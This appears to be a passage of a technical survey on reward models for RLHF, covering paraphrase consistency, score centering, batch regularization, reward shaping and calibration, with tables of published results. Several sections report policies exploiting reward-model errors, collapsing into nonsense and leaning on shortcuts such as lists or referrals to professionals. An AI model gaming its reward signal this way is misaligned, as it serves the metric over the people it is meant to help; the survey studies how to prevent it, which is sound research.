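A variable that carries no information about the response has μ = 0 and s = 1, so its penalty is zero. Training keeps a variable that distinguishes between responses only if it lowers the preference loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds.

An information bottleneck should filter out details that happen to fit a few training pairs. It is less suited to removing a bias such as length, because length takes little information to encode and often predicts the label. A strong bottleneck could also discard knowledge that matters only on unfamiliar prompts, and GRM is designed to keep that knowledge.

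### Consistency across paraphrases

A reward model should give similar scores to two responses that say the same thing in different words. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering benchmark examples in ways that should not change which response is better. Leading reward models were much less accurate on the altered examples, and sometimes did significantly worse than chance.

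Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. A simple way to do this is to add the squared difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's score to the loss. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, this training roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by altering the inputs, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. When the reward models were used for alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs from alignment with a standard reward model.

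The method depends on the quality of the paraphrases. If a paraphrase introduces a subtle error, this training teaches the model to ignore it.

### Consistency along a response

Standard reward models learn to score only the last token, so their outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, trains every output to predict the final score. It adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

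- the squared difference between each token's score and the final score
- the squared difference between each token's score and the next token's score

The training code treats the later score in each difference as a constant, so the penalties pull earlier scores toward later ones and not the reverse. The best prediction at each token is the average final score of responses that begin the same way. PPO's value model estimates the same kind of quantity.

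Nikulkov tested the method on recent models of up to 32 billion parameters, training on 90% of the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset and evaluating on the rest. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent for scores taken at the midpoint and end of the response.

| Starting model | End, plain → coherent | Midpoint, plain → coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 → 84.2 | 48.0 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 89.7 | 50.4 → 78.1 |
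| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 52.0 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 → 93.6 | 60.1 → 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 92.5 | 51.1 → 84.7 |

Accuracy on complete responses barely changed. Midpoint accuracy reached 88.9% for a model that would have scored 60.1% with plain training, although the abstract reports a rise from 50%. On RewardBench 2, which uses data from other sources, the method improved results for the larger models, especially in the safety and focus sections.

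The main benefit is that the intermediate scores become usable. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers contains 10 where it should have 8, and the score drops sharply at the wrong number. One model can also serve as both the reward model and the value model in PPO. Sharing the model this way cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar policy quality.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

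Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a relevant response should reveal what the user asked. They train a separate decoder to reconstruct an internal representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. They train it on four responses per prompt so that differences in style tend to average out. The reconstruction error s is low when the response clearly reflects the prompt.

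They then freeze the decoder and train the reward model with

loss = −log σ(Δ + k(s_c − s_r))

where s_c and s_r are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses. Although Lu and colleagues call this regularization, the reward model can't change either error. The extra term is a fixed margin of k(s_r − s_c) for each pair, and it does nothing directly to preserve information in the reward model's hidden states. If training reaches its optimum, each score equals the plain score minus ks, so responses that reflect the prompt more clearly get a bonus.

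The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent for Gemma 2 models trained on 70,000 pairs. The overall figure is the share of all pairs ranked correctly.

| Section | 2B, plain → with decoder | 9B, plain → with decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 → 96.9 | 96.4 → 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 54.8 → 59.0 | 63.4 → 68.9 |
| Safety | 83.2 → 79.1 | 89.7 → 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.2 → 71.6 | 82.9 → 89.9 |
| Overall | 72.5 → 74.5 | 83.2 → 86.8 |

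These results are for the best value of k. At 2B, a competing method that augments the training data scored higher overall, at 75.5%. In best-of-8 sampling with the decoder-trained model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

The decoder ranked an original response above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses. It therefore seems to detect style more than quality, which may be why it helps on Chat Hard.

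Safety accuracy fell at both sizes because a good refusal often reflects a dangerous request less clearly than a harmful answer does. Lu and colleagues already switch the term off for the most extreme 7% of pairs, where the chosen response looks much less relevant than the rejected one. They also warn that the decoder can favor a response that is on topic but factually wrong.

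## Do the zero point and scale of the scores matter?

Unlike auxiliary losses, which act on the hidden states, some regularizers act on the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, and with one label per pair it doesn't fix their scale either. The zero point and scale can affect the policy even though they don't affect held-out accuracy.

### A free constant for every prompt

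Suppose we add a number C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The new score difference is

(r_chosen + C(x)) − (r_rejected + C(x)) = r_chosen − r_rejected

so the loss stays the same, even if C(x) differs from prompt to prompt. The table shifts one prompt's scores up by 5 and another's down by 3.

| Prompt | Original scores (chosen, rejected) | C(x) | Shifted scores | Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
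| 1 | 1.2, 0.4 | +5 | 6.2, 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.9, −0.6 | −3 | −2.1, −3.6 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The chosen response to prompt 2 scored 0.5 higher than the rejected response to prompt 1 before the shift and 7.5 lower after it. No preference pair compares responses to different prompts, so both sets of scores fit the training data equally well.

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt is often harmless. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, so the constant cancels. It also cancels in RLOO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms that sample several responses per prompt. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses, and GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Even in PPO, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

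The constant does matter for ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that it makes the median and minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless. If three models have offsets of −10, 0 and 10 on some prompt, and their scores otherwise vary by a few points, the minimum is always the first model's score and the median is always the second's, so each uses only one model. The average is safe for ranking responses to one prompt, because the offsets shift every response's average by the same amount.

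Adding a constant to a prompt's scores can also change which responses pass a fixed threshold. If a developer keeps every training example that scores above 1, only the chosen response to prompt 1 passes under the original scores, but both responses to prompt 1 pass under the shifted ones. The constant can also add noise to reinforcement learning. If the algorithm compares every score with one running average for all prompts, it treats every response to prompt 1 as good and every response to prompt 2 as bad. These errors cancel on average, but they make individual updates less reliable. PPO's value model can learn each prompt's offset, but that makes its task harder.

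### Centering during training or afterwards

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a penalty on the sum of the two scores:

loss = −log σ(Δ) + η(r_chosen + r_rejected)²

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would reward large sums. This is presumably a misprint.)

The shifted scores of prompt 1 sum to 11.6, so with η = 0.01 the penalty is 1.35, more than three times the preference loss. The penalty lowers both scores equally until they reach 0.4 and −0.4. Δ is still 0.8, so the penalty sets the midpoint of the two scores but doesn't stop them from growing apart.

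This separation holds only if no response appears in more than one pair. If A beats B and B beats C, the scores in both pairs can sum to zero only if A and C have the same score. If the data includes all three pairs from a ranking of A, B and C, and the scores average zero, the penalties add up to η times the sum of the squared scores, so they shrink the scores slightly.

Under this penalty, zero marks the midpoint between the two responses in a typical training pair, not a fixed level of quality. If both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are poor, the penalty pulls the two pairs toward the same average score. A threshold at zero therefore wouldn't separate good responses from bad ones, but the penalty is good enough for an ensemble, which only requires its members to share a zero point.

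Open training libraries offer the penalty as an option. In April 2025, Hugging Face's TRL library left it off by default, though the documentation recommended a coefficient of 0.01. The *reward config* for EasyDeL, another library, sets a default of 0.1, ten times TRL's recommended value.

The older approach subtracts a constant after training. Stiennon and colleagues made their human-written summaries average zero, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with labelers' demonstrations. This can't change what the model has learned, and it gives zero a useful meaning, roughly "as good as a typical human answer". But one constant can't remove offsets that differ between prompts. Subtracting the overall average of 1.475 from the shifted scores in the table leaves prompt 1 averaging 4.3 and prompt 2 averaging −4.3.

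A related method from statistics both fixes the zero point and limits the scale. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) adds an imaginary competitor with a fixed score of 0 and gives every real competitor one win and one loss against it, each with weight ρ. For a reward model, this would add −ρ[log σ(r) + log σ(−r)] to the loss for each response. When r is near zero, this term is almost the same as a squared penalty of ρr²/4. Unlike with the penalty on the sum, the loss for a pair with a single label is then smallest at a finite Δ, about 2.8 for ρ = 0.1.

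### The batch-wise penalty

Hong and colleagues proposed a penalty on the whole batch, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), as a remedy for overfitting:

loss = average Bradley–Terry loss + λ(average of all scores in the batch)²

The reward head's score is the product of three numbers: the length of the weight vector w, the length (or norm) of the hidden state h, and the cosine of the angle between them. The length of w hardly changes in training, so Hong and colleagues focus on the hidden states. They argue that too much variation in the hidden states' norms is the main source of overfitting. They borrow the idea from work on image classifiers, where growing outputs lead to overconfidence.

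To test the penalty, they labeled responses with a gold reward model, ArmoRM, and trained on one pair for each of 51,200 prompts. The responses came from 17 language models. Four test sets then varied what was new:

- the same prompts, with two other responses from the same 17 models
- 12,800 new prompts, with responses from the same models
- the original prompts, with responses from four new models
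- new prompts and new response models together

The first test has one pair per prompt and uses accuracy. The others have four responses per prompt and use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table compares the plain loss with BSR at λ = 0.001.

| Reward model | Same prompts and models (accuracy, %) | New prompts (τ) | New response models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
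|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

BSR improved every out-of-distribution result, although the gains were negligible for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The largest rise in τ in the table was 0.024, which means that the share of pairs the model ordered correctly rose by about 1.2 percentage points. New response models caused a much bigger drop than new prompts did, with or without the penalty.

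The researchers then used the two Qwen2.5 3B reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. The gold score kept rising with the BSR model but leveled off in the second half of training with the plain one. The penalty's effect on the zero point can't explain this, since RLOO cancels any constant added to the scores. The difference must come from how the models ranked responses or how far apart they scored them.

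### The 5%, 7% and 40% gains

In a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on the 80,000 curated Skywork pairs and evaluated them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies their style. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more attractive style, such as greater length and more formatting, while in the easy ones the correct response does. The table shows accuracy in percent.

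| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hong and colleagues report this as a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks. Hard accuracy rose by 4.3 points at λ = 0.001 and 7.9 points at λ = 0.01, but easy accuracy fell by nearly as much and the overall score didn't change. This looks more like a weaker preference for attractive style than better detection of subtle errors. It could still be useful because, according to Hong and colleagues, earlier work found that hard accuracy predicts a policy's performance best and that easy accuracy has almost no relation to it.

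The plain model in the first row is a checkpoint released by Skywork's developers and was not trained under matched conditions. But the other three models all come from the same team and show the same steady tradeoff, so a difference in training setup is unlikely to fully explain it.

Finally, the researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the plain 8B model and another against the one with λ = 0.001. They tested both policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare their responses with a reference model's and corrects the win rate for length.

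| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2,247 |
| Plain reward model | 8.41 | 2,180 |
| Reward model with BSR | 9.02 | 1,337 |

The reported 7% increase in win rate is relative. The win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.6 points, which may be noise because the sampling error with 805 prompts is around 1 point. The responses were 40% shorter than those of the starting policy and 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the plain reward model. This drop in length is far too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the RM-Bench result.

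### Do hidden-state norms cause the overfitting?

The experiments show that BSR reduces the spread of the norms and often improves generalization, but they don't show that the smaller spread causes the improvement.

One difficulty with BSR is that Hong and colleagues print a penalty and a gradient that don't match. The penalty is the square of the batch's average score, so it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount and is zero whenever high and low scores cancel, as 50 and −50 do. The printed gradient is instead proportional to each individual score, which would be correct if the penalty were the average of the squared scores. Hong and colleagues say that BSR restrains extreme scores, but if their code followed the printed penalty, any such effect was indirect.

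The norms also vary little. In the plots for the two 3-billion-parameter models, they range from about 91 to 93 for Llama and from 174 to 186 for Qwen. All else equal, a 2% longer hidden state gives a score only 2% larger. Most of the difference between good and bad scores must therefore come from the direction of the hidden state.

Hong and colleagues compared BSR with three other losses, and the results give their account mixed support. One loss adds separate terms that push each chosen score up and each rejected score down. They expected this loss to spread the norms further, and it did worse than the plain loss. But it also treats every chosen response as good in absolute terms, which could hurt performance for other reasons. It tends to center the scores too, so a fixed zero point doesn't by itself improve generalization. Another loss divides Δ by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), which makes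 the scale of the scores irrelevant. It did worst on every test. They conclude that the norm contains useful information and needs only gentle regularization. A simpler possible explanation is that the division caps the predicted probability at σ(√2), or about 80%, however clear the preference.

Xie and colleagues tested this independently with Gemma 2B and 80,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. On RewardBench, BSR scored 72.23 and the plain loss 72.25. They also tried layer normalization before the reward head, which rescales the hidden states and should let their norms differ much less, and this scored 72.25 too. This is only one model and one dataset, but intervening directly on the supposed cause did not change the average score. Their own explanation is that pairs with similar hidden states get weak updates, which concerns the distance between the two states rather than the norm of each.

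A proper causal test would hold the norms constant while letting the scores grow, then do the reverse. Until someone runs that test, it is better to treat the spread of the norms as a symptom that sometimes accompanies overfitting.

### Scale and the KL penalty

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before reinforcement learning. If the transformation always maps a higher score to a higher reward, it preserves the ranking of responses, which a training-time penalty can change. Such a transformation has no effect on held-out accuracy or on best-of-n with a single reward model, but it can still greatly change the policy that reinforcement learning produces.

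With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, as in GRM's derivation. If β = 0.5 and one response scores 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4. Doubling all the scores raises this factor to 54.6, as halving β would. A reward model whose scores have grown through long training therefore weakens the KL penalty even if β stays the same.

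Both runs in the AlpacaEval comparison used β = 0.05, but the plain reward model's scores spanned roughly 6 points during training and the BSR model's roughly 2. The same β was therefore a relatively stronger restraint in the BSR run, which may have affected the win rate. The stronger restraint can't explain the shorter responses, since it would have kept their length closer to the starting policy's.

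### Standardizing and clipping

Standardization subtracts the mean score μ and divides by the standard deviation s. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO implementations do this before they subtract the KL penalty. Maximizing r/s − β × KL is the same as maximizing r − sβ × KL, so if s = 4, the penalty becomes four times as strong in the original units. Standardization therefore makes one value of β usable for reward models with different scales. But the transformation is linear, so an outlier stays just as extreme relative to the other scores.

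Standardizing over all prompts together also leaves the prompt offsets in place. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-engineering agents and standardizes scores within each task instead, because Bradley–Terry scores have no shared scale across tasks. It fits the scores to comparisons between attempts that had the same outcome, suppresses standardized scores near zero, and then centers and bounds the result. An attempt that can't be compared with any other gets no extra reward.

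Clipping sets scores above an upper limit to that limit and scores below a lower limit to that one. Between the limits, the balance between reward and KL penalty doesn't change. Above the upper limit, a higher score doesn't increase the reward, so only the KL penalty still acts on the policy, pulling it back toward the reference model. The drawback is that clipping gives all responses above the upper limit the same score, even if some are better than others.

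### Shaping against a reference response

Smooth curves can flatten high scores without a sudden cutoff. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if it would beat the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability of that, so maximizing the average reward favors responses in proportion to a power of their chance of being good.

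In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, raw scores multiply the second response's relative odds by 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. The log-sigmoid reward multiplies those odds by 1.01.

The log-sigmoid curve also helps when combining reward models. Suppose one response beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probabilities of 90% and 90%, and another with 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the product is 1.8 times as high for the balanced response.

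*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference responses. This method is called Preference as Reward (PAR). The slopes in the table show how much one extra point of raw score adds to the score after each transformation.

| r − r_ref | Log-sigmoid reward | Slope | Sigmoid reward | Slope |
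|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Dividing β by the slope gives the strength of the KL penalty in the original units. At the reference, the penalty is twice as strong with the log-sigmoid and four times as strong with the sigmoid. Four points above the reference, it is more than 50 times as strong with either function. For bad responses, the log-sigmoid keeps almost the full incentive to improve them, while the sigmoid removes nearly all of it.

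Both methods need to subtract a reference score for each prompt, which cancels the arbitrary constant C(x). Otherwise, the curve would act differently on a score of 6 than on a score of 1 even if C(x) were the only difference between them. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt as the reference. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference to their results, and applying the curve with a fixed reference of zero made them worse. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid with no reference subtracted did much worse than PAR with a single reference response.

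### Results from reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO at many values of β, using Anthropic's dialogue data. At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid reward led to higher win rates than raw scores, according to two separate judges. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid reward also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional. Because the comparison is at equal KL divergence, the benefit isn't just the effect of a stronger KL penalty.

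Fu and colleagues compared more transformations but with less control over the KL penalty. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting policy, judged by DeepSeek-V3, and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Squared penalty in reward-model training | 0.0 | 1.45 |
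| Standardized | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means the policy collapsed. In one example, the policy answered a request for presentation slides about chips in aerospace with a string of phrases about "celestial gardens". Standardization and clipping probably failed because they used running averages. As the policy found higher-scoring responses, the mean rose and the clipping limits rose with it, so scores had no fixed ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced the problem.

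Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores so far, did almost as well as the sigmoid. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping rewards small relative to the KL penalty rather than from the shape of the curve. The penalty in these runs was very weak, at β = 0.005. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate, so a fairer comparison would tune β for each method. Over a second epoch of training, however, the sigmoid's win rate held up while that of simple rescaling fell.

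Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards help because they make the value model easier to train. Their theorem limits the variance of the returns to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. At the γ = 0.999 they used, that limit is a million, so the theorem explains little. A simpler and stronger argument is that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above one quarter.

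Tests with other models and algorithms fit this explanation. On Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO collapsed with raw scores but not with PAR, for both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no value model and already standardizes scores within each prompt. With Llama, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3 4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

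## Can the predicted preference probabilities be trusted?

The log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards treat σ(r − r_ref) as the probability that a response would beat the reference. This works only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the rates at which people prefer the responses. Among pairs in which a calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins about 80% of the time.

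### How to measure calibration

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plots the average prediction in each bin against the share of responses that won. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal. For example, responses given a 95% chance of winning might win only 80% of the time.

Preference datasets record which response won, so a developer who plotted only the chosen responses would see a win rate of 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, with the label reversed the second time.

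The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − actual win rate|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so computing it doesn't require bins.

Suppose three reward models favor the same response in each of 100 pairs. That response wins 90% of the time in the 50 clear pairs and 60% of the time in the 50 close ones, so all three models have an accuracy of 75%. Model B's score differences are three times as large as model A's, and model C's are the same size for every pair.

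| Model | Prediction on clear pairs | Prediction on close pairs | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 75% | 0 | 0.165 |
| B | 0.999 | 0.771 | 75% | 0.135 | 0.185 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |

For model B, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.099 + 0.5 × 0.171 = 0.135. Model C has a perfect ECE even though it doesn't distinguish clear pairs from close ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies process reward models, warns that binned metrics can give good scores to constant predictions like this. The Brier score penalizes such predictions, but even a calibrated model doesn't score zero, because single outcomes are partly random. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same data.

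### What should the probability match?

Suppose that in every pair of a test set, 75% of people prefer response A, and the model always gives A a probability of 0.75. The model's measured error depends on which labels the developer compares its predictions with.

| Label | How often A wins | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's choice | 75% | 0 |
| Majority of three random annotators | 84% | 0.09 |
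| Majority of the whole population | 100% | 0.25 |

RewardBench is closest to the last row because its labels are verifiable. A model that correctly predicted how often annotators would miss a subtle bug would look underconfident on this benchmark.

A developer might instead want the model to predict the share of people who prefer A in each pair. A single label per pair can't fully test this, since model C passes by predicting 0.75 for pairs whose true shares are 90% and 60%. With labels from several annotators per pair, the developer can compare each prediction directly with the observed share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble in which each reward function counts as one vote for the response it scores higher. On every pair, the share of votes for a response should match the share of annotators who prefer it,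 and the paper measures the average squared difference between the two.

They prove that an ensemble of on the order of 1/ε reward functions is enough for an error of ε, although finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. Their trained ensembles had a lower error than the best possible single reward function. But that comparison assumes a single function predicts either 0% or 100%. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts σ(Δ) would be a stronger baseline.

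Another option is to ask annotators to estimate how many people would agree with them. For *Beyond the Binary* (2024), three annotators labeled 150 pairs partly by making such estimates. The paper concludes that ordinary reward models represent divided opinion poorly.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers plotted accuracy against the difference in score between two responses. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers saw this as a reason to trust the scores in reinforcement learning, as long as the scores stayed within the range tested.

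The scores were less reliable on unfamiliar responses. On the HHH-Alignment comparisons, the 52-billion-parameter reward model made three confident errors, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst error involved two human-written responses, whereas the training data contained only model-generated ones.

The researchers also split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against the first model. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but the second later gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model.

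Recent measurements of expected calibration error (ECE) vary widely. *RewardUQ* reports an ECE mostly below 0.10 on RewardBench for reward models trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, even though the test data came from other sources. Predictions from smaller models clustered around 0.5 and were slightly overconfident away from it. These figures are favorable because the study first excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation data. By contrast, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.267 on RewardBench for its baseline reward model.

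In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each prompt, they converted the scores of the four responses into probabilities that each was the best. The printed formula divides each raw score by the sum of the scores, which fails when scores are negative, so it presumably should use their exponentials. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for the focus and safety sections and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the latter two, a tiny error can make a response entirely wrong, which makes confidence a less reliable sign of correctness.

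Some of this correlation is automatic, because average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most 5 points in a model that is right 95% of the time, but by up to 40 points in one that is right 60% of the time.

Tied pairs provide another test, because a model that matched human opinion would give each response about a 50% chance. *Diverging Preferences* tests a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. When the annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave its own preferred response an average probability of 0.84. When most of them called a tie, the average was 0.76. Small random differences in score would push this average slightly above 0.5, but not as high as 0.76.

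### When Bradley–Terry training distorts probabilities

A model can predict preferences perfectly and still be wrong about how often something happens. Shi, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (November 2026). They studied a language world model (which predicts the results of an action), not a reward model.

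The 1.5-billion-parameter model read a description of a simulated robot arm about to push a cube past a protected object. It assigned probabilities to 12 possible events, defined by where the cube ended up, whether it dropped and whether the object was touched. The researchers simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, control delay and position error, which gave the exact frequency of each event. After the model was trained on these frequencies, its estimates of the chance of a hazard on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

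The researchers then trained the model further on comparisons. For each one, they drew an actual outcome, and an automatic judge picked whichever of two candidate events was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss used the events' own probabilities as their strengths:

loss = −log[p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser))]

This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto events that never occurred in any of the 80 simulations of that push. This happens because an event can win a comparison by being closer to what happened, even if it never happens itself. Suppose a cube stops on the left in half of the simulations and on the right in the other half, never in the middle. When it stops on the right, "middle" is closer than "left", so "middle" beats "left" in half of their comparisons. It also beats "right" in half of theirs, and "left" and "right" split their comparisons evenly. The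 Bradley–Terry loss therefore gives all three events a probability of one-third.

More data doesn't help, because the loss has its minimum at the wrong probabilities. Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated that the optimum would misplace an average of 37.9 percentage points of probability. The trained models misplaced 33 points with 16 comparisons per push and between 38 and 43 with 64 or more. Expected calibration error (ECE) over all events, a standard check, would have understated the problem. It rose only from 0.002 to about 0.04, although roughly a third of the probability was misplaced.

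The practical harm depended on how the researchers used the probabilities. Their rule allowed a push if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23%, a threshold chosen for the original model. After Bradley–Terry training, the rule wrongly blocked about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss in utility, but this requires the outcome data that comparisons were meant to replace. Some of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible events, all of which counted as hazards. With those events removed, about 29 points were still misplaced, but the average loss in utility was small.

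Their proposed correction models the judge explicitly:

loss = −log[sum of p(y) over all outcomes y that would lead the judge to this decision]

In the cube example, "left" beats "middle" only if the cube stops on the left, so p(left) equals the win rate, one-half. Comparing "right" with "middle" gives one-half for p(right), which leaves zero for the middle. The corrected model, trained on the same comparisons as the Bradley–Terry model, misplaced only about half a point. But the method requires knowing the judge's exact rule, so Shi and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool, not something developers could deploy.

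The Bradley–Terry loss estimates how often people prefer one response to another, which is the usual target for a reward model. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that reward models mispredict human choices, but it does show why σ(Δ) shouldn't be read as the probability that a response is correct or safe. People could prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one in 60% of comparisons, and a perfectly calibrated reward model would then predict 60%.

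### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for overconfidence comes after training. The developer freezes the reward model and divides every score difference by one positive number, the temperature T:

p = σ(Δ / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs. A T above 1 moves predictions toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. For model B in the earlier example, the best T is 3, which turns its predictions into model A's. Dividing Δ by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so accuracy stays the same.

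*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, calls temperature scaling probably the most widely used method of its kind. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) favors it partly because its single parameter is less likely to overfit a small calibration set. The calibration pairs must not come from the training data. During training, larger score differences keep lowering the loss on pairs the model already orders correctly, so a temperature T fitted to the training pairs would be too small.

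*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tests a model that has no reward head and judges responses by the similarity of their embeddings. This model is also overconfident. Its ECE ranged from 0.235 to 0.402 across six benchmarks, and a single temperature of 20.1 reduced this to between 0.032 and 0.062. In a two-way comparison, that temperature turns a prediction of 90% into 53%, which is reasonable for a judge that is barely better than chance. Fitting a more flexible curve to each benchmark reduced the error further on some but raised it from 0.062 to 0.122 on JudgeBench.

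Platt scaling adds an offset, p = σ(aΔ + b). For a preference pair, b should be zero because swapping the responses has to turn p into 1 − p, and this leaves temperature scaling with T = 1/a. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling to reward models trained on feedback from chatbot users. With a and b fitted on half of RM-Bench's normal-difficulty pairs, the ECE on the other half was 0.028. This shows that the method works on similar data, but not that the same a and b would suit other prompts.

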